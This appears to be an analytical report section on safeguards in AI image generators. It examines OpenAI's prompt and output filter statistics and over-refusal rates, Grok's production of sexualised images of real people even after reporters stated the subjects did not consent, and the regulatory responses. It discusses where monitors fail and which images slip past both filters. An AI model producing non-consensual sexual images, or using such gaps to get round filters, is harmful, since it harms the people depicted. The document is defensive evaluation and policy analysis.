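OpenAI has the same control over its closed-weight image models, because every request passes through its own software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the developer interface. OpenAI checks both the request and the finished image, so it isn't obvious how much the prompt filter adds. In April 2026 the company published counts that show this unusually directly.

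### From classifiers to models that reason about rules

DALL·E 3 combined several checks on the text with an output filter, and OpenAI kept that general plan when it moved image generation into GPT‑4o in March 2025. The chat model could refuse to start the image generator. If it didn't refuse, classifiers scored the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and a match blocked the request. CSAM classifiers and what OpenAI calls a reasoning monitor then checked the finished image. The monitor is a model that takes text and images as input and works through OpenAI's content rules before it reaches a verdict.

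OpenAI loosened its rules at the same time. It had tried to stop the DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, but it allowed GPT‑4o to draw adult public figures unless they opted out. It also allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings, and hateful symbols in a critical or educational context. Such rules are hard to enforce with a classifier that only detects swastikas. A model that can consider context has a better chance of telling a history poster from propaganda.

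At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic pictures of children, so a classifier sorted uploaded images into those with a realistic child, those with a realistic adult and those with neither. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children. About 80% of its "child" labels were correct, and it wrongly gave that label to about 270 other pictures. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit pictures of themselves.

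In Images 2.0, released in April 2026, safety classifiers check the request first, and the reasoning monitor checks both the model's inputs and the finished image. For Images 2.5, released that September, OpenAI describes the first step as a set of policy checks by a language model. OpenAI also began analyzing the prompt and the uploaded pictures together. An ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can be harmful together, for example if the edit makes a real person appear to be under arrest.

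### What the chat model's refusals cost in March 2025

OpenAI measured how much the chat model's refusals added to GPT‑4o's other filters. Outside testers tried to obtain forbidden images, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. The test scored how often the system avoided producing rule-breaking images and, separately, how often it avoided refusing acceptable requests.

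With only the prompt and output filters, the safety score was 0.955 and the score for not over-refusing was 0.941. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the safety score to 0.971 but lowered the other to 0.856. The table shows these scores as error rates, along with OpenAI's other tests.

| Test | Unsafe: filters only | Unsafe: with chat refusals | Over-refusal: filters only | Over-refusal: with chat refusals |
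|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outside testers, all topics | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Outside testers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Outside testers, violence, abuse and hate | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Machine-written conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the outside testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results that the filters had let through, but more than doubled over-refusal. Both effects were largest for violence, abuse and hate, where the system refused one in five allowed requests. OpenAI's rules also depend most on context in this area, and the chat model apparently refused many requests for fictional battles along with those for gore. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in DALL·E 3, which refused far more harmless prompts through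 ChatGPT than through the developer interface.

The last row is more reassuring about ordinary use, since over-refusal stayed below 1%. Oddly, though, its unsafe rate was higher than the rate for people trying to break the rules. OpenAI chose these prompts from across its safety categories, so they were probably not a random sample of what users type. The company doesn't give the number of prompts or the share that asked for something forbidden, so the 7.1% can't be read as the share of ChatGPT's pictures that break the rules.

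### The 685 rule-breaking images

The GPT‑4o test shows what the chat model's refusals added, but it measures the prompt filter and the output filter together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports their effects separately. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated an image for each. An automated grader judged every image ten times, and by consensus 685 of them (22%) broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 each filter would have caught.

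The prompt filter caught 529, the output filter caught 598, and at least one of them caught 658. OpenAI also reports that the prompt filter alone caught 60 and that neither caught 27. Subtraction gives the other two cells of the table, 469 caught by both filters and 129 caught by the output filter alone.

| | Output filter caught | Output filter missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt filter caught | 469 | 60 | 529 |
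| Prompt filter missed | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

With the output filter alone, users would have seen 87 rule-breaking images. The prompt filter stopped 60 of these, which reduced the number to 27, a fall of 69%. Those 60 images are only 8.8% of all the rule-breaking images, but the 69% figure is more useful to someone who cares about what reaches users.

The output filter contributed more than the prompt filter. With the prompt filter alone, 156 rule-breaking images would have got through, or 5.0% of all the images generated. With the output filter alone, the share would have been 2.8%, and with both it was 0.9%. These results suggest that a service able to run only one of the two would do better with the output filter.

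The counts also show how far the two filters make the same mistakes. The prompt filter missed 156 of the 685 images and the output filter missed 87. If a miss by one filter made a miss by the other no more likely, the expected number of images missed by both would be

685 × (156/685) × (87/685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, about a third more. The prompt filter caught 78% of the images that the output filter caught, but only 69% of those that the output filter missed. Some images were difficult for both filters, perhaps because both the request and the violation in the picture were subtle. The link is weak, and chance could just about produce a gap of this size in a sample of 685.

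Estimating the safety of a layered system by multiplying miss rates assumes that the filters fail independently. Here that method would predict that the two filters together catch 97.1% of rule-breaking images, but they caught 96.1%, so it understates the number of images that get through by a quarter. The filters were still much closer to independence than to complete overlap. With complete overlap, adding the prompt filter would have left all 87 misses in place.

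### Reasons for caution about the counts

OpenAI's image layer may check prompts as well as images. The company attributes the layer's 598 catches to the reasoning monitor, which also checks the prompt in the live service. If the monitor had access to the prompt during the test, the image layer got some of the credit for checking text, and the figure of 60 understates what text checks add.

The grader adds further uncertainty because it is automated, like the monitor, and the two may miss the same kinds of images. A rule-breaking image that the grader passed was not included in the 685, so it could not count as a miss. Shared errors would therefore make the output filter's recall look better than it is. The card includes no comparison of the grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers.

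The largest gap in OpenAI's reporting is how often the filters block harmless requests. OpenAI reports what the filters did with the 685 rule-breaking images but not with the other 2,427, although the filter presumably flagged some of those prompts too. It also gives no false positive rate for ordinary requests, although it had published over-refusal scores for GPT‑4o a year earlier. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can judge how many harmless requests are blocked in exchange for the 60 extra catches.

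A rough calculation shows how much the false positive rate matters. If one request in 1,000 were as hostile as OpenAI's test prompts, and the prompt filter wrongly refused 1% of the rest, then in a million requests it would stop about 19 rule-breaking images that the output filter would have missed. It would also refuse nearly 10,000 harmless requests, or more than 500 for each image stopped. If it wrongly refused only 0.1%, that number would fall to about 50. GPT Image 2 almost always returned an image in IMPLICIT-Bench, which is some evidence that OpenAI's false positive rate is low.

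The figure of 60 doesn't include all the benefits of a prompt filter. The filter also acted on 469 images that the output filter would have blocked anyway, but it would have done so before the model made them, which saves computing time. Acting before generation matters much more for CSAM, because US law bans generating it at all and an output filter can act only after the image exists.

### Thinking mode and the harder cases that remain

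Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model can search the web, plan the picture and make several images from one prompt. Thinking mode produced so few rule-breaking images on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough of them, for a total of 6,944 images. The expected figures in the table assume that the two filters' misses were unrelated.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
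|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Rule-breaking images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the output filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Caught by neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected to be caught by neither | 20 | 56 |
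| Uncaught, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

OpenAI says the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% comes from how it trained the thinking model. The model learned to turn a hostile request into a safe one and draw that instead, a method OpenAI calls safe completions. The effect is similar to prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3, but here the rewriting is part of how the model plans its picture.

OpenAI doesn't explain why both filters did worse in thinking mode. The most likely reason is that the thinking model had already changed most of the requests that were obvious enough for the prompt filter to catch, so the rule-breaking images that remained came mostly from requests that were harder to recognise.

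If its counts are scaled down to 3,112 images, thinking mode would have produced about 99 rule-breaking images whose prompts the filter caught, 81% fewer than the 529 in instant mode. Rule-breaking images whose prompts the filter missed fell by only 30%, from 156 to about 108. The thinking model and the prompt filter therefore prevent many of the same rule-breaking images, so each adds less when the other is in use.

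The number of images that both filters missed barely changed, at 27 in instant mode and 26 in thinking mode on the same scale. Training the model to avoid unsafe pictures removed more than two thirds of the rule-breaking images before any filter acted, but it made almost no difference to how many would have reached users. The training may still be worthwhile, because the service would depend less on its filters if one failed, and fewer users would get a flat refusal.

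The thinking-mode figures are less certain than the sample size suggests. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once, so a single prompt could account for several of the 464 images. If a few such prompts happened to pass the filter, they could noticeably lower its recall. OpenAI doesn't report how many different prompts the 464 images came from.

### Images 2.5 on a different test

OpenAI published its card for Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. The model comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI compared both with Images 2.0 on the same set of hostile prompts.

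| Model | Safe image generated | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0, but neither version's improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits a comparison of two models on the same prompts. It counts only the prompts on which the models' results differed. If neither model is safer, each of these prompts is equally likely to go against either model.

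The results for sexual content show why small numbers defeat such a test. Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 2.07% of these prompts and Sunburst for 0.52%, a fourfold difference. OpenAI gives percentages and not counts, but these would fit as few as four images against one. If they came from five different prompts, the chance of a split at least that uneven between equally safe models would be

2 × (1 + 5) / 2⁵ = 0.375

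This is far above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Images 2.5 may well be safer than its predecessor, but OpenAI would need a larger test to show that. The extremism figures are even less reliable, because the fall from 2.56% to zero could be a single image among 39 prompts.

The filters' contribution to safety also varies widely by category. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe image for only 10.4% of prompts, and OpenAI's checks blocked 89.1%. For political content, it produced a safe image for 90.4%, and the checks blocked 9.2%. Without the checks, sexual content would probably have had by far the highest unsafe rate. With them, both versions had their highest unsafe rate in a category that covers violent and non-violent wrongdoing, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare. Images 2.0 had a rate of 2.45% in that category, but this difference wasn't significant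 either.

In these results, OpenAI's "blocked" column now combines requests stopped before generation with images stopped afterwards, so the calculation of what the prompt filter adds can't be repeated. Separate figures would have been useful because OpenAI changed the prompt filter between the two models. A language model that checks requests might catch more of the subtle ones than the earlier classifiers did, but it might also share more of its mistakes with the reasoning monitor.

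The figures in the two cards aren't directly comparable. In April, uncaught images from Images 2.0 in instant mode made up 0.87% of the total, but in September the same model showed unsafe images for 1.64% of prompts. The prompts, the grader or the filters' settings may have changed in between. On the same prompts, Sunburst did at least as well as Images 2.0, although its 1.09% in September is higher than the older model's 0.87% in April. The 2.9% for GPT‑4o in 2025 comes from yet another test, so the figures don't form a trend.

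The rate of unsafe images is surely much lower for everyday requests than in these hostile tests. But at 4 billion images a week, one unsafe image in a million would still mean 4,000 every week.

OpenAI released Images 2.6, which can also make short animations, on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, which covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and how images are marked as AI-generated. As with Images 2.5, a lower unsafe rate would be evidence of progress only if the older model was tested on the same prompts.

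### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Google publishes much less about how well its safeguards work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) compares human ratings of the model's picture quality with those of rival models on 16 kinds of task. On safety, it lists six kinds of forbidden content, four kinds of evaluation and six kinds of safeguard, but gives no results for unsafe images or refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) follows the same pattern. Both cards list "safety filtering" as a safeguard but don't explain whether it acts on the prompt, the finished image or both.

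Without figures from Google, outsiders have to test its filters, which aren't necessarily worse than OpenAI's. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, gave Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, a safe rate of 52% on the public benchmark T2ISafety. Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 40%. The evaluation found that Google's model tended to change risky prompts so that the picture came out safer, much like OpenAI's thinking mode, while Seedream either blocked a request or produced something toxic. Google's 52% can't be compared with OpenAI's 99%, because OpenAI chose its own prompts and its own grader.

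In January 2026, before the release of Images 2.0, outside testers still obtained violent and sexual images from ChatGPT that OpenAI's rules forbid, according to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*.

Even OpenAI's fuller cards leave out some results. OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could produce diagrams that help someone make dangerous biological substances, and in a few cases a bioweapons expert judged the images accurate enough that they might help a novice. In response, OpenAI applied a special biological policy to every input and output, and tested its monitor on 772 images of this kind. It says the monitor's recall and precision are comparable to those of its text-based systems but gives neither number.

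Both companies say the least about training data. The Images 2.0 card doesn't mention filtering it. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says in one short paragraph that it filters its data and uses safety classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. The paragraph doesn't make clear whether OpenAI removes all adult sexual content or only some of it. The results for sexual prompts don't answer this question, because they don't show how many blocked requests would have produced an explicit picture.

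Google's two image cards refer readers to the cards for the language models on which the image models are based. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering out pornographic and violent content, and content that breaks laws on CSAM, "on a case-by-case basis". The passage covers text, pictures and other data together, so it is unclear how strictly Google filtered the images used to train the image model. The Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which in turn refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies and evaluation methods. Google's (2026) training-data summary for the European Union also treats the image and text models as one family.

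OpenAI was more open about this in 2022, when it reported how much of DALL·E 2's training data its filters had removed. Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 card gives such a figure. A percentage removed or a recall figure would reveal little to rivals interested in the data or to people looking for gaps in the filters, though fuller details could help both. OpenAI still publishes more when it chooses to. The card it released in November for its CSAM classifier (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on the composition of the dataset, the removal of duplicates, performance by demographic group and known limitations.

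## Grok in early 2026: restrictions added after release

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added some important restrictions to its chatbot Grok only after users had made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its filters for Images 2.0 before releasing the model.

xAI had introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in summer 2025, as Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, recounts. On 29 December, X, the social network that Musk also owns, gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user needed only a photograph and a few words. Many asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and the results appeared publicly on X. Some of the photographs showed children. Vergnolle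 (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that some of the altered pictures also showed children being physically harmed.

### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December. Using AI-assisted classification, it counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That suggests about three million among all 4.6 million images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests about 23,000 overall.

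The larger figure has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, even assuming every image was classified correctly.

The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. It used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted in the first week of January, and another to judge whether they were sexual. Staff then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's total includes almost two million images of women, or about 180,000 a day. The two estimates are close, though both relied on AI classification and covered many of the same days.

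Both figures may include images that were not abusive. CCDH did not assess whether the people pictured had consented, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have altered photographs of themselves, and some pictures may not show a real person. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images of children as CSAM, but CCDH counted sexualised images, some of which may fall outside the legal definition. However, the sample covered only images that Grok posted publicly on X, so it left out any made privately.

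### What xAI and X changed

X at first held its users responsible. In early January, its safety team warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Journalists who asked about the problem received only the reply "legacy media lies" (PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

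The companies then restricted the tool in two stages.

| Date | Restriction | Where it applied | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could generate or edit images | Grok on X | Access |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account on X, for all users | The request |
| 14 January | No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | The Grok account and the chatbot inside X, in places where such images are illegal | The request and the user's location |

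The first change cut off most users but didn't alter what the remaining subscribers could ask for. In theory, X can identify a misbehaving subscriber more easily because it has their card details. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Even when X can identify someone, it does so after they have made the picture.

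The editing rule of 14 January was the first of these changes to restrict what users could request, and it applied to subscribers too. X described it only as "technological measures", which could mean checking the prompt, the uploaded photograph or the finished picture.

The geoblock, which restricted Grok based on the user's location, covered generating new pictures of real people. The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* quotes the part of X's statement that limits the geoblock to the Grok account and "Grok in X". That wording leaves out Grok's separate app and website. The geoblock also doesn't protect someone in a country that bans such images from a user in a country that allows them, because it depends on where the user is, not where the person pictured is.

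### What testers found afterwards

Testers soon found that the restrictions differed between services. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* calls the result of the January changes a patchwork of limitations. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after X restricted the feature, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

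Desmarais reports that a think tank analyzed content users made with Grok in mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority of it showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence that the restrictions failed, because xAI offered an adult mode and a sexual picture of an invented adult would not break the new rules.

The most informative test came from Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures of people and told it that the subjects did not consent. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round, including 31 for which the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a second round five days later, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). A difference this large would arise by chance about one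 time in ten, so it is only slight evidence of improvement.

The reporters wrote their prompts to resemble real abuse, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users obtained such pictures. But systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which shows that existing technology could readily refuse them.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters also found the public Grok account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images. The restrictions seem to have worked much better on the public account than in the chatbot. Reducing the number of public images limited the harm, since a picture posted under someone's photograph can humiliate them in front of people they know, but it didn't do much for people whose sexualised images were made in private and shared elsewhere.

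In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated content. A new filter on requests doesn't solve the hosting problem, because it doesn't delete pictures that already exist.

### Why a filter cannot establish consent

A woman choosing swimwear for a holiday and a colleague who wants to humiliate her could upload the same photograph of her and ask for the same change of clothes. The finished pictures could also be identical, so no classifier that examines only the prompt, the photograph and the finished picture can distinguish the two requests.

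Filtering the training data doesn't solve this problem either. As with GLIDE (filtered), the person comes from the user's photograph and may be a child even if the developer removed children from the training data. A model can also put someone in a bikini without having been trained on explicit images.

For pictures of adults, a service can refuse a whole kind of edit, as X did on 14 January, but this also blocks people editing pictures of themselves and shops showing swimwear on a model. Or it can collect proof of consent, which is slow and requires confirming that the person consenting is the person in the photograph. Consent cannot make a sexualised picture of a child acceptable, so the difficulty is recognising when a photograph shows a child, which OpenAI tried to do with its classifier for photographs uploaded to ChatGPT.

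In the Reuters test, reporters told Grok that there was no consent, and it often produced the pictures anyway. This was a more basic failure because, although a prompt filter can't establish that someone has consented, it can act on a prompt that says they haven't.

### The case for xAI's approach

xAI's emphasis on the user has some merit. The person who asks for an abusive picture knows far more about the victim and the purpose than the company does, and ordinary photo-editing software doesn't ask for proof of consent either. Sexual images of consenting or invented adults are legal in many countries, and a company may reasonably offer them. Limiting some rules to places where the images are illegal respects those differences. X also went beyond a purely local rule when it blocked edits of real people into revealing clothing for all users.

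The comparison with photo-editing software is weakest on scale. Making a convincing fake by hand takes skill and time, whereas Grok needed only a few words and posted the result where millions could see it. Punishing users also depends on finding them, and often on the victim finding the picture first. xAI also appears to have invested little in prevention. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

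### Investigations in Britain, the United States and the EU

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. It called the changes made two days later a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, and the Information Commissioner's Office began its own (CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*). Ofcom also announced that its researchers would audit X and its Grok service in February and March, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*).

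The Ofcom case was still open on 14 October, the date of the last update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and it planned another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

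British law covers a picture shared on X in the same way whether a person or an AI made it. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the law does not cover a chatbot that only lets users interact with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that this limits what it can do about standalone chatbots.

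California announced an investigation on 14 January. Vergnolle notes that lawsuits accuse xAI of training Grok on CSAM and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails".

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that both countries now require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours. The EU has no fixed deadline. Faster removal limits how far an image spreads but does not stop the model from generating it.

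The EU is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of CSAM as low risk. In early December 2026, the investigation still had no outcome.

### The EU's requirement for safeguards

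The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) goes further, amending the AI Act to ban certain systems that make CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

A company may not put an image generator on the EU market if making such material is its intended purpose. That covers "nudify" apps. A general-purpose generator such as Grok falls under the ban only if it meets both parts of another test, set out in the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces:

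- The system's design, training or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. Its introductory text gives examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, filtering finished images and limiting use. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Restricting a tool to subscribers would probably not be enough on its own, because it leaves paying users' requests unchecked. Under this test, the refusals by three rival systems in the Reuters experiment would be evidence against xAI, though the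 ban did not yet apply in January.

The law requires systems intended to make intimate images of real people to collect reliable proof of consent. For other systems, it relies on safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

The ban on intimate images is narrower than X's own rule in one respect. The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and no sexual activity is shown. It would therefore usually not cover an edit that puts an adult in an ordinary bikini. X says it blocks such edits, which were a large part of the complaints in January. CSAM is defined separately, and that definition does not depend on consent.

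Open-weight models are a harder case. Under the law, the corrections a company must make depend partly on how the model was released. But the article doesn't define "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether attaching a ready-made add-on, such as those Suriyakumar and colleagues tested, would count.

The law's introductory text also lets testers check whether a system can produce CSAM, but only in member states whose national law gives them a defence. In those states, this could allow the direct tests that US law prevents.

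National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. It has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).
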